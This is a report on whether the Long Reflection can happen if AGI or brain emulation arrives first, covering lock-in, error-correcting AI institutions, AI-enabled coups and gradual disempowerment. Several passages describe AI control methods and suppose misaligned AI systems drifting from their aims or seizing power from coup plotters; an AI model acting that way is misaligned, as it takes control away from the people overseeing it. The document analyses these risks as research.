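# Can the Long Reflection survive if artificial general intelligence or whole-brain emulation arrives first?

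## What is the Long Reflection, and what does it assume will come first?

The Long Reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, once safe from existential catastrophe, works out what is worth doing with its future before it takes steps it cannot undo. The idea comes from William MacAskill and Toby Ord, two Oxford philosophers who helped start effective altruism, a movement to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. MacAskill described the period in two podcast interviews in 2018, and Ord made it part of a larger plan for humanity in his book *The Precipice* (2020). They want people to think first about whether to settle other stars and galaxies, how far to alter the human body and mind, and whether to aim at one future or let many different ones unfold.

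Ord and MacAskill speak of a Long Reflection lasting at least centuries, and two technologies may arrive sooner than that. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and it may arrive within years or decades. Whole-brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that person would. No one has yet emulated a human brain, but AGI could speed up the research. If either technology comes first, people will settle some of the questions reserved for the Long Reflection before it begins. How much that damages the plan depends on what it assumed would come first, and Ord and MacAskill made different assumptions about that.

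### Why wait at all

*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects MacAskill's early statements, in which he argues from past moral errors. Aristotle was a committed and very able moral thinker, yet he defended slavery as a precondition for some people's good lives. People today probably hold beliefs that later generations will find just as bad. If further thought can uncover such errors, and if some coming decisions would spread them across space for millions of years, then it is better to think first and keep options open in the meantime. MacAskill granted that a philosopher sounds self-serving when he calls philosophy extremely important, but he replied that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the premises. The premise most open to doubt is that moral philosophy makes progress at all.

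The delay looks short compared with the future at stake. MacAskill put the time left at half a billion to a billion years on Earth, and a hundred trillion years before the stars burn out. A million years is one hundred-millionth of that longer span, the same share as about 25 seconds in a life of eighty years. He compared the delay to the time a person ought to spend thinking about their own values before committing to a career.

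He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in January 2018 that the Long Reflection would start once extinction risk was close to zero and technology was far more powerful, when people would have "basically vast intelligence compared to what we have now". Perhaps ten billion people would then spend 10,000 years debating what is of value. He hoped they would find an aim that many different value systems could endorse, because people who share an aim can coordinate on it. Failing that, he expected a compromise, with part of civilisation devoted to art and ordinary human flourishing and other parts to something like pure bliss.

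Hilary Greaves and colleagues put the idea in more academic terms in the 2019 research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre. They described a long period in which civilisation "dedicates itself to working out what is ultimately of value", perhaps with improved cognitive ability. They suggested that a decision such as attempting to spread to the stars might justify it. They left open whether humanity is in, or is likely to reach, a situation that warrants such a period, and how to put it into practice.

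### Ord's three phases

Ord set out a three-phase plan in conversation with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. In the first phase, humanity achieves existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. In the second, the Long Reflection, it takes as long as it needs to work out what a great fulfilment of its potential would look like. In the third, it puts the answer into practice. Ord compared this to dealing with a house fire, where the owners put out the flames, fit alarms and sprinklers so that the house is never at risk again, and only then decide what to do with it.

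Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave two examples in which people survive: a collapse so complete that survivors can never rebuild civilisation, and a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and cannot be removed. The second is a case of lock-in, an event that sharply reduces how much some important feature of the long-run future can vary. Genetic engineering, reliable lie detection or pervasive surveillance might one day make an oppressive order permanent. In such a case, Ord said, the lock-in is itself the catastrophe, even if the suffering and waste come later.

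Ord's definition of catastrophe excludes the case where humanity survives and stays free to change course, but keeps doing the wrong thing for millions of years. He called this a failure to achieve our potential, because humanity never loses the ability to turn back. Wiblin thought such an outcome almost as likely as catastrophe. The first of the three phases is meant to prevent sudden and permanent losses, and the second is meant to stop a safe civilisation from drifting into a poor use of its safety.

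Ord concluded from this division that people alive now should concentrate on getting humanity through the present dangers, since only they can do it, and leave the question of the best possible world to their successors. This is sensible advice if the two jobs can be done separately. That may not be possible if AGI arrives early, because its builders may have to make choices about values to make it safe.

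Arden Koehler, interviewing Ord alongside Wiblin, asked whether the Long Reflection would end up looking like ordinary politics. Ord acknowledged the risk. He wants a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years, rather than a truce that reflects who held power when it was made, and he thought present political discussion fell well short of that. He took some comfort in how few people now fight over the ideal future, which lets philosophers and novelists discuss it relatively calmly. But he added that this might change once people realise they could actually bring those futures about.

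### How long, and what people could do meanwhile

Proposed lengths for the Long Reflection differ by a factor of thousands. EA Forum's *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry, lists several, including one from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI and philosophy. MacAskill repeated his figure to the podcast host Lex Fridman in *William MacAskill*.

| Who proposed it | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|
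| Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020) | centuries, or more | EA Forum |
| MacAskill, to Wiblin (January 2018) | 10,000 years, or tens of thousands | MichaelA |
| MacAskill, to Fridman | perhaps tens of thousands of years | Fridman |
| Greaves and colleagues (2019) | perhaps tens of thousands of years | EA Forum |
| Wei Dai (2019) | thousands or millions of years | EA Forum |
| MacAskill, to Lucas Perry (September 2018) | perhaps a million years | EA Forum |

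MacAskill arrived at his number by asking what share of an enormous future would be reasonable to spend on thought, and Ord called his a guess. None of these numbers is based on an estimate of how long moral inquiry takes. Ord also said the length should depend on the decision. A few extra centuries of thought would hardly matter before a voyage to another galaxy, which would take millions of years, but other choices might need much less. MichaelA suspected that humanity would, and should, spend under 10,000 years on the entire Long Reflection.

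Ord expects life and progress in most areas to continue during the Long Reflection. He offers as a model the Renaissance, whose intellectual projects ran for centuries across many fields while people got on with everything else. He told Fitch that many people would have other things to do, and that those who wished could join a public conversation. Humanity can act before the inquiry is finished, but under his rule it needs to be confident about the broad shape of its aim before each "bold and potentially irreversible action".

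The rule applies to steps that might turn out to be major, irreversible mistakes. MichaelA explained this to a forum reader who feared that only a totalitarian world government could impose such a period. People could still do minor things, and things they were already confident were good, even if the effects would last. They could cure a disease, for example, but would have to wait before launching ships to claim other galaxies or remaking human nature. MacAskill listed changes that people could pursue throughout because they look good on almost any moral view: higher intelligence, better knowledge of the world, more empathy, more free time, and more cooperation.

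MacAskill called it reckless to take obedient AI systems that run the economy and tell them to find out what is right and then do it, although he has sympathy for the view that there are moral facts to find. He would have the AI systems do moral philosophy, offer arguments and perhaps create new experiences for people to learn from, while humans kept the judgement about right and wrong. Any transfer of that judgement to machines would be gradual and might take a very long time.

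Ord's notes add that humanity cannot keep every option open, since some options, such as deliberate extinction, destroy the rest. Ord preferred to make such options slow or difficult to choose, as constitutions do by requiring a delay or a large supermajority, rather than lock in even this one ban. Later generations could then still revise the rule if they found a reason to.

MichaelA doubted that anyone had a detailed answer to how a company or state would be stopped from breaking the rule. He still saw reason for modest hope, because a humanity that had reached existential security would already have had to solve much the same problem. Preventing catastrophe includes preventing lone actors from causing one. That argument is fair, but it requires the first phase, which was already hard, to solve the enforcement problem too.

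### How safe is safe enough

Ord puts the existential risk of the next hundred years at about one in six. If every century carried a risk *r*, humanity would last 1/*r* centuries on average. In *How can we save the world?*, Ord worked out with Greenberg (2021) that a risk of one in six gives about six centuries, and even 1% gives only a hundred centuries, when *Homo sapiens* has already survived for some 2,000. He puts the risk from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes much lower, at around one in 10,000 per century, or one in a million per year.

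Existential security requires keeping risk low for far longer than a century. If the annual risk *r* is constant, the chance of catastrophe over *T* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*T*, which is close to *r* × *T* when *r* × *T* is small. If the target for total risk is 0.1%, the annual risk can therefore be at most about 0.001 divided by *T*.

| Period to be covered | Annual risk allowed | Compared with Ord's figure for natural risk |
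|---|---|---|
| 500 years | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | twice as high |
| 10,000 years | 10⁻⁷ | a tenth |
| 1 million years | 10⁻⁹ | a thousandth |
| 10¹⁴ years, until the last stars burn out | 10⁻¹⁷ | a hundred-billionth |

The bottom row is the strict reading of existential security, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could show that the annual risk was one in a hundred million billion. Humanity could also get there with a risk that keeps falling. If it falls fast enough, the total risk stays bounded however long the future lasts. For example, a risk of 0.05% in the first century that halves every century afterwards adds up to 0.1% for all time. Ord made the same point to Greenberg, saying that humanity has to bring the risk down and then keep bringing it down.

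The upper rows are more encouraging. A reflection of five centuries could tolerate a total risk of twice the natural level, so humanity would have to remove nearly all the danger it poses to itself. Over 10,000 years, natural hazards alone would add up to a risk of about 1%, ten times the target. Reflections that long or longer would therefore also need some defence against asteroids and supervolcanoes. The centuries Ord describes would be much easier to protect than MacAskill's million years.

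In 2020 Ord gave a 50% chance that humanity would create something more intelligent than itself within a hundred years, and an 80% chance that humanity would stay in charge of its future if that happened. Multiplying the 50% by the remaining 20% gives the 10% he assigned to a catastrophe from AI, which is most of his one-in-six estimate of total existential risk over the century. While AGI lies ahead and carries a risk of that size, nobody can claim to meet even the easiest row's annual risk of two in a million. Existential security thus requires either that AGI already exists and has proved safe, or that some dependable arrangement prevents anyone from building it. In both cases humanity has made a momentous decision about AGI before the Long Reflection starts.

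### The problem of order

The question is pressing because transformative AI could arrive before the Long Reflection begins. Ord expected the present dangerous period to last a few centuries at most, and the Long Reflection to take further centuries after that. By July 2026, his median date for transformative AI was 2038, as he told Wiblin (2026) in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. His 80% interval ran from about three years to more than a hundred, and he could not rule out its arrival within nine months. By transformative AI he meant AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of science, which differs slightly from this report's definition of AGI. In 2020 he had given a 50% chance of something that sounds similar within a hundred years.

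Ord thinks such a wide range is honest, because experts disagree widely and often forecast different things under the same name. They were already uncertain in 2016, when a survey asked more than three hundred machine-learning researchers when AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On average, as Ord reported to Fitch, they gave a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. On both Ord's forecast and the survey's, AGI will probably arrive well before several centuries of reflection could finish. If Ord's interval leaves equal probability outside each end, he gives at least a 10% chance that AGI will take more than a century, and this is the only part of his forecast that leaves much time for the original timetable.

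The same dates have different implications for MacAskill's version of the Long Reflection, which assumes that advanced technology comes first. In 2018, Perry summarized the sequence to him as work on computer science, governance and strategy on the way to AGI and perhaps superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human in almost every field), followed by a long period of philosophy. MacAskill agreed. Advanced technology therefore can't overtake his Long Reflection by arriving early. But if the transition to AGI fixes the world's values or hands control to a few people, there will be no open choice left to reflect on.

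Some readers of *The Precipice* drew the opposite lesson, that AGI would make a long reflection unnecessary. One of them argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that once an AI system shares human aims, people could reflect with its help and finish quickly. This has some merit, because what matters is the amount of thinking, and thinkers who ran a thousand times faster would get through 10,000 years of it in ten. But some of the work may be impossible to speed up. Ord told Wiblin in 2026 that even a superintelligence might need calendar time to learn senior jobs, because no number of copies can experience events that have not happened yet. Learning how a new way of life turns out over generations seems to need calendar time too, as does building trust between rival states. A shorter reflection is still plausible, but the argument assumes an AI system that already has the right aims, and someone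 must choose those aims before the reflection can help.

Another reader put this worry to Ord directly in March 2020, suggesting that humanity might have to lock certain things in on the way to security and so never get the chance to reflect. The reader saw two ways this could happen. Governments might build up policing and global control to guard against destructive technologies until free thought died out. Or AI designers might have to make choices that nobody could easily reverse in order to avoid disastrous misalignment, and would need some idea in advance of what to value.

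Gertler, a moderator of the forum, had told readers that Ord would record his answers on video. Ord had already given a partial answer in the notes to *The Precipice*. He conceded there that existential security means locking in a commitment to avoid catastrophe, which is in tension with a principle of minimal lock-in. He proposed accepting a few constraints because they prevent much larger ones, and making them very hard to overturn instead of absolute. He added that some ethical questions might be even more urgent than security, and that people should look for these and work on them at the same time.

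This deals better with the first route than with the second. Constitutions with a high bar for amendment are familiar, and later citizens can still amend them. Whether anyone could change the aims of a superintelligent AI system is a technical question that can't be settled by a supermajority rule. The remark about urgent ethical questions comes closer to addressing the second route, since it allows that part of the second phase may have to happen during the first. Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson later based objections on the same tension.

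Another answer is to hold the technology back. In 2026 Ord told Wiblin that he favoured a moratorium on superintelligence. He prefers that word to "pause" because a pause ends by itself, whereas a moratorium lasts until society finds a compelling case for lifting it. He also thought that building superintelligence would be very hard to justify if less than half of humanity wanted it. His position in effect applies the Long Reflection's rule, that no irreversible step should be taken without sufficient confidence, to AI in the first phase, before there is any security.

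In a 2018 essay that MichaelA excerpted, Lukas Gloor, who writes on reducing future suffering, questioned whether humanity can simply survive and rely on wiser descendants to sort out the values. He argued that this reasoning applies only to futures in which careful and compassionate people are in control, and those futures need the least help. He expected most of the suffering he worried about to come from events that pass a point of no return by accident. He did allow that survival keeps some option value, since descendants will know more and may still have risks to reduce. His objection is stronger now that forecasters expect AGI sooner, because a transition to AGI is an obvious candidate for such a point.

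### Four orders of events

MacAskill's account assumes that AGI comes first. In that case, some group of people will have chosen the AI systems' goals and who commands them before reflection starts. The people reflecting would also have extraordinary help from AI with science, argument, and perhaps security. MacAskill separated the problem of control, which is getting AI systems to run an economy without disaster, from the question of where society ought to go, which he wanted to postpone. The plan survives AGI arriving first if developers can solve the control problem without settling that question. If safe AI needs a full account of what is good, the question can't be postponed, and whoever writes that account will have done the work of the Long Reflection in a hurry.

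If whole-brain emulation comes first, nobody has to write human values into a machine, because an emulation is a person who runs as software and already has human values. Emulations can also be sped up, so a population of them might fit centuries of thought into a few years. But Ord wanted to reserve for the reflection a question he had asked Fitch, whether all humans should continue to share certain qualities or change in many directions. People who can be copied and edited will start to answer that question in practice from the first day. They might also do AI research at high speed, which could leave little calendar time to complete the reflection before AGI arrives.

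If AGI and whole-brain emulation arrive close together, institutions would have to decide who controls AGI and what rights emulations have at the same time, with no experience of either. Ord told Wiblin that a sudden jump in AI capability could deprive society of warning shots, the smaller accidents that usually prompt regulation. Sudden jumps in both technologies at once would make this worse. Protections for the ability to reflect would need to be in place beforehand, since there would be little time to design them afterwards.

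A century or more without either technology suits Ord's original sequence best, though the sequence would still be difficult. Without AI, his estimate of the risk of catastrophe this century falls from one in six to roughly 7%, mostly from other human-made dangers such as engineered pandemics. Five centuries at that rate would carry about a 30% chance of catastrophe, so security would still have to come before any long reflection. A hundred years is also shorter than the centuries Ord asked for. But the delay would give people time to build institutions, reduce the other risks, and discuss the future while conditions are still fairly calm. It is also the only one of the four orders in which a large part of humanity could consider whether it wants AGI or emulation before somebody builds them.

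## How could AGI fix values and institutions before reflection is finished?

In most of the orders just described, AGI arrives before the Long Reflection has ended, so the plan depends on whether people can still change course afterwards. History is somewhat reassuring, because no regime has frozen its values for long. Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich, for example, lasted twelve years. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report from the research organisation Forethought, that AGI could end this pattern. They think people could use it to build an institution that pursued almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

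Their claim is about what would be feasible, and they say little about how likely it is. They acknowledge that almost nobody may want an institution whose aims its founders could never revise. The claim also has three conditions: developers must have solved alignment (the problem of making AI systems that reliably share the aims of whoever builds them), the institution must have no serious military or economic rival, and it must not meet a stronger alien civilisation.

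Value lock-in endangers the Long Reflection if it happens before the reflection is finished, but lock-in need not be a mistake. Finnveden and colleagues define it as the point at which powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to adopt any others. By that definition, a society that has thought for so long that it will probably never change its mind has also locked in its values, even if it is still willing to listen.

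### Why earlier regimes did not last

States have changed for several reasons, and AGI could weaken each of them. Some states fell to outsiders, and others lost confidence when they compared themselves with outsiders. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because they could see richer and happier societies elsewhere. A world government would have no outsiders to defeat it or to compare itself with. States also change when leaders die and their successors want something different, but AGI systems need not age, and medicine might stop people from ageing. Stopping human ageing may matter less than it seems, since the researcher Anders Sandberg has estimated that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer.

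New technology has also changed values. Farming favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped spread Protestantism. That influence would fade once people had invented everything important, or sooner if one coalition were so far ahead that no invention could help a weak rival overtake it. Rebellion is the remaining cause of change. Coups usually need soldiers or police to join in or stand aside, and a regime that had replaced them with loyal AI systems would no longer depend on their consent.

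### Storing values without loss

An institution that wants to keep its values must first record them, and writing does this poorly. The Bible still influences people, but nobody can ask the people who wrote it about a technology they never saw. AGI would let an institution store a mind that could answer such questions. This might be an emulation of a founder, or an AI system that had discussed many borderline cases with the founders and could judge, for example, whether a new voting scheme still counted as democracy.

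Hardware faults corrupt digital records by flipping individual bits. The simplest remedy is to store each bit several times and use the majority value, since the chance that random faults corrupt most of the copies falls exponentially with the number of copies. The noisy-channel theorem from information theory implies that more efficient codes can make the chance of error in long messages as small as desired, using only a fixed multiple of the original storage.

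Computation needs protection too, because one faulty step can corrupt everything after it. Several machines can carry out each step and pass on the most common result. With this error correction, a computation of *w* steps takes a number of steps proportional to *w* log *w*. The overhead per step only doubles when the computation grows from 10¹⁵ steps to 10³⁰.

Error-correcting code can't save a computer from a meteorite that destroys every bit at once, so the institution would keep copies in many places and replace any that it lost. Only a worldwide disaster, or someone acting deliberately, could then destroy the record.

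### Keeping AI systems to the stored aims

A perfect record has no effect unless someone or something acts on it. Today institutions have to delegate to people, who have their own ambitions. Finnveden and colleagues expect that AI systems could eventually be more dependable, because developers can test them in many simulated situations and perhaps read their reasoning directly. They concede that nobody yet knows how to align AGI, but they think lock-in requires only an easier version of this. AI at about human level would be enough, even if it were slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could forbid cheaper systems it did not trust. The AI's values would only need to be close to the founders', and a founder might prefer a close match that stays fixed over relying on many generations of heirs.

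Error correction ensures that a program runs as written, but it does not prevent value drift, because an AI system might change its aims as a result of something it has correctly learned. People's values seem to be spread across habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and new experiences can shift them. The same may be true of AGI, so the institution would need ways to keep to its goals even if some of its AI systems drifted.

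An institution that relied on AGI could often reset most of its systems to a tested state, so that they had little time to change. When a novel or important decision came up, it could start an unaltered copy of the original system, tell it only what it needed to know, and ask for a ruling. For jobs that need long experience, less experienced copies could supervise. For example, one system might work on an engineering problem for months while copies that had spent far less time on it approved or rejected each design.

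Supervisors also need a way to tell drift from learning. They could suspect drift if a system's wishes plainly contradicted the original values, if a less informed copy rejected those wishes after hearing a fair summary, or if the system's conclusions depended on the order in which it heard the arguments. To test for order effects, the institution could run many copies, give each the evidence in a different order, and let them compare conclusions. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that such treatment could seriously wrong the AI systems if they have morally important experiences, but unscrupulous rulers might do it anyway.

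### What a majority vote can correct

A majority vote can remove drift that is effectively random. Suppose an odd number *n* of copies each independently give the wrong answer with probability *p*. The chance that most of them are wrong is the sum of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) over every *k* greater than *n*/2, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* copies out of *n*. With *p* = 1% and three copies, the chance is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The table applies the formula to an institution that makes one decision a day for a million years, or about 365 million decisions.

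| Copies that vote | Chance that the majority is wrong | Wrong decisions expected in a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 3.7 million |
| 3 | 3 in 10,000 | 110,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 3,600 |
| 11 | 4 in 10 billion | 0.16 |
| 21 | 3 in 10¹⁷ | 0.00000001 |

The improvement depends on the copies making errors independently. Suppose that once in every million decisions some argument or situation misleads every copy in the same way. The institution would then make about 365 wrong decisions in a million years, even if it consulted eleven billion copies instead of eleven. Finnveden and colleagues consider independence a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for larger disturbances. The assumption is especially doubtful for copies of one mind, which share training, concepts and blind spots. Giving the copies different backgrounds helps, but it may also make them disagree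 more about what the founders meant.

An institution that feared such shared errors could avoid the inputs that cause them. It could design weak AI systems to recognise troublesome arguments and keep them from the other systems, and it could stop any inquiry that might unsettle its values. Even incoherent values could last this way, as long as nobody did the philosophy that would expose the incoherence. This is the worst feature of the scheme for the Long Reflection, because an institution could easily protect its values from drift by banning reflection.

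### Disasters and rivals

Natural disasters would pose little threat to a dominant institution run by AI systems. Asteroids and supervolcanoes endanger humanity mainly by filling the air with dust, which blocks sunlight and kills crops. AI systems could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared, and they would not catch diseases.

The institution would also have to stop people from overthrowing it. Because AGI could do every essential job, a strike would achieve little, and opponents would have to take some harmful action that the institution could detect. At the extreme, it could assign an AI observer to every person. Finnveden and colleagues put the 2022 price of hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain at about $10 an hour. At that price, one observer would cost about $88,000 a year, which is more than almost any country produces per person. But the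 price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and after a 100-fold fall an observer would cost less than $900 a year. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough, provided it prevented weapons of worldwide destruction, rival powers and unauthorised departures into space.

They regard the preservation of information and the defence against disruption as solid, but they are less sure about controlling AI systems' aims because they cannot exclude every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, which a civilisation could achieve while remaining completely static. To last a trillion years, it would have to leave Earth before the Sun destroyed the planet, and it might meet aliens. Aliens aside, they still think a society could more likely than not stay stable for that long. An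 institution that held its values for even 10,000 years would outlast several of the proposed reflections, so a Long Reflection could fail on a much shorter timescale.

### Hanson's reply

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson criticised an earlier version of this argument, from MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. MacAskill had reasoned that AGI systems could copy themselves and so live forever, and that a group which used them to take over the world could keep its values in force indefinitely. (He has since extended his case in "Persistent Path-Dependence".)

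Hanson replied that immortality guarantees neither stable values nor a takeover. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not die either, but it "consistently rots". It is also easy to imagine immortals competing with one another without any of them taking over. Hanson thought MacAskill's argument depended on a "foom", a sudden leap in which one AI system outgrows everyone else, and he doubted this would happen. He also expected competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, far too late to rescue a Long Reflection.

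These points weaken the argument from immortality, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman don't rely on that argument alone. Unlike a nation, an institution run by AGI could consult unaltered copies of its founders and reset its members. Software rots largely because the systems and needs around it change while the stored code stays the same. An institution that controlled its surroundings could slow that change, or stop it if it accepted stagnation. Hanson's objection has more force against an institution that wants to keep growing and inventing, because it would face situations its founders never considered.

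They suppose that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself, so their argument does not require a takeover by foom. They leave open how likely anything like this is, and Hanson's doubts still apply to that question.

### What evidence of AI reliability can show

Tests of how well current AI systems follow their instructions bear on the alignment condition. When a system breaks a rule its developers gave it, that is evidence that they could not yet build a dependable institution out of such systems, but only weak evidence that nobody ever could. Unreliable AI does not keep the future open, either. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if developers keep building more capable and more numerous AI systems without solving alignment, misaligned AI will probably end up in control of the world. Humans would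 then lose control of the future even though nobody had managed to preserve the values they intended.

Good behaviour in tests would be only limited evidence of long-term reliability. Suppose the institution that makes one important decision a day for a million years accepts a 1% chance of making even one disastrous error in that time. Its chance of a disastrous error on each decision must then be below about 3 in 100 billion. Testers who see no failures in *n* independent trials can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*, so they would need about 110 billion trials without a failure to be that confident the institution meets the limit.

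An institution with many AGI copies might be able to do that, but its tests would cover only the situations that testers can produce. For example, an AI system could behave well until someone showed it the factors of a particular enormous number. Anyone can check such factors by multiplying them, but no tester could find them. The institution would therefore also need to inspect how its AI systems reach decisions. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that developers could eventually build AGI transparent enough for this, if they were willing to pay for it.

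### Seizing power with AI's help

A million-year institution could arise without anyone planning it, if a group seized power for ordinary reasons and later discovered that it could keep that power. A coup normally needs many soldiers, police and officials to carry out orders, and any of them may refuse or warn others. If AI systems did that work, a small group controlling them would need far fewer accomplices. Automated surveillance and policing would also make mass protest much less effective.

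In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) announce a report that focuses on how someone might use AI to seize power over a single country. They add that similar dynamics could let someone take over the world, and they consider the risk comparable in importance to a takeover by AI itself.

Lock-in could happen gradually. Finnveden and colleagues point out that rulers need not achieve complete stability at the start, or even decide what they want to preserve. They might secure a few decades of stability, use that time to secure a few centuries, and settle their values along the way. If AGI sped up politics and war, people might live through many upheavals in a single year. Anyone who wanted to keep power, or just to stay safe, for a normal lifetime would then want much more stable institutions than exist now, even if they had no grand plans.

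*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, makes the fair objection that concentrated power is not in itself a permanent loss. Anyone who predicts that it will be permanent has to explain why the usual means of correction would fail. Automated soldiers and police might defeat a rebellion, but foreign states might still be able to respond, so a coup in one country leads to global lock-in only if that country is, or soon becomes, far ahead of the others.

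Such a lead may be hard to keep. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a forum post about Anthropic's AI model Mythos, predicts that competitors and eventually open models will match its ability to attack digital infrastructure. It warns that a small group with little expertise could then cause disruption at an opportune moment, which may be enough for some coups. If this is right, the rapid spread of AI makes a coup easier to attempt but a worldwide monopoly of power harder to hold.

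The plotters might also lose control of their own coup. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that the plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them and could not easily use people to keep those systems in check. If the systems were misaligned, they could keep the power and lock in values that no one had chosen.

### Losing influence gradually

Humans could gradually lose control without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human labour and thought, which gives people influence even when they aren't trying to exert any. AI would weaken that dependence, and the influence that comes with it.

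In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI systems did most of the work, less money would go to workers, and firms would have less reason to produce what workers want. A firm that insisted on close human oversight would lose ground to rivals that did not. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to educate citizens or give them a say, as already happens in some oil-dependent states. Culture could change in a similar way. Ideas that badly harmed the communities holding them have tended to disappear along with those communities, but AI systems could keep such ideas in circulation.

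Kulveit and colleagues explain why these systems may not correct each other. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them, while the companies used their profits to influence law and public opinion. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked, so aligning individual AI systems would not be enough to prevent it.

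This outcome differs from the lock-in described earlier because nobody would have chosen the values that guided the future, and those values might keep changing. It would still defeat a Long Reflection, since people could reach conclusions but have no power to act on them. In the milder version, the loss could be easy to miss because people might stay rich and comfortable, with a lively culture that had little effect on anything else.

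Interviewing David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, Wiblin objected that if people own the AI systems, they also own the profits, so they need not become poorer. Duvenaud replied that the English aristocracy had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution and still missed most of the new wealth. So owners can lose their position, although in that case the wealth went to other people.

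Another reply is that people with trustworthy AI advisers would ask them where events were heading and act on the warning. This works for people who still have some power when the warning comes, but less well if most AI systems serve companies and governments whose interests differ from the public's.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) makes a broader criticism in *Why do we need social singularity*. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as the force that drives society and describe only feedback that makes matters worse, with no meaningful opposition. People act on what they expect. For example, customers who hear a rumour that their bank will fail may withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. Similarly, the expectation of advanced AI could set off mass movements, conflict and policy reversals before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls such a break a social singularity.

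Kulveit and colleagues considered resistance, but they expected competition to wear it down and automated policing to suppress it. Neither reason applies fully at the start. Strikes and refusals work while economies and armies still need people, so opposition has its best chance early. Jedlička's criticism therefore gives reason to think a smooth loss of human power is less likely. It is less reassuring about lock-in generally, because serious social conflict also gives somebody an opportunity to seize power.

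### Using the same stability to protect reflection

The methods that could preserve a tyranny could also preserve the conditions for a Long Reflection. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists all change except through a few processes people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. It might protect free speech, forbid weapons that could end civilisation, and stop any faction from imposing its values, while leaving people to decide what to do with the future. Some stability of this kind may be necessary, because even a 0.1% chance each year that somebody locks in bad values would add up to 39% over five centuries and near certainty over 10,000 years.

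Like Ord, MacAskill accepted a little lock-in to prevent worse lock-in, which he called the lock-in paradox. Hanson thought MacAskill had overlooked the danger that a central power strong enough to promote reflection and limit competition between nations could also freeze their values. He guessed that values would converge much faster under such a power than under open competition. He also doubted that expert deliberation had changed values much in the past, which makes the risk harder to justify.

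Methods for preventing drift do not remove this danger, because they can block improvements as easily as corruption. An unaltered copy of the founding AI system would object to a corrupt ruler, but it might also object to a moral discovery that its founders could not have foreseen. An institution that protects reflection has to permit some changes that its founders would have rejected, and a faction could exploit this by presenting its takeover as moral progress. Locking in procedures that outsiders can check, such as holding votes and allowing critics to publish, would be safer than asking a guardian to judge whether society had become wiser.

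## What would whole-brain emulation change?

Whole-brain emulation would change who takes part in a Long Reflection as well as what help they have. An institution that wanted to keep its founders' values might consult an emulation of one of them, but the emulation would also have opinions of its own. It could think much faster than a biological person, be copied many times in an afternoon, and live indefinitely. Whoever controlled the computer it ran on could also alter the emulation's mind.

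### From a brain to a running emulation

In 2008 Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for emulation in which researchers would scan a brain, turn the scan into a working model, and then run the model on a computer.

At present, scanning a brain in enough detail destroys it. Researchers preserve the brain with chemicals after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. In September 2026 a large collaboration published the connectome of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. *A connectomics milestone* (Google Research) describes it as the largest brain map to date, and *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) counts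 166,691 neurons in it.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest human sample mapped in enough detail to trace connections between neurons is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of a brain. Researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. The cost per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion.

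The second step is further behind. A connectome shows where neurons connect, but electron microscopes reveal little about the chemistry that determines how each neuron behaves, so researchers also need recordings from living brains. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons individually at the same time. The closest anyone has come is about 80%, in young zebrafish. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such recordings of a whole mammalian brain to remain extremely difficult. They propose that researchers learn to predict function from structure in worms, flies and fish, and then apply this to maps of larger brains.

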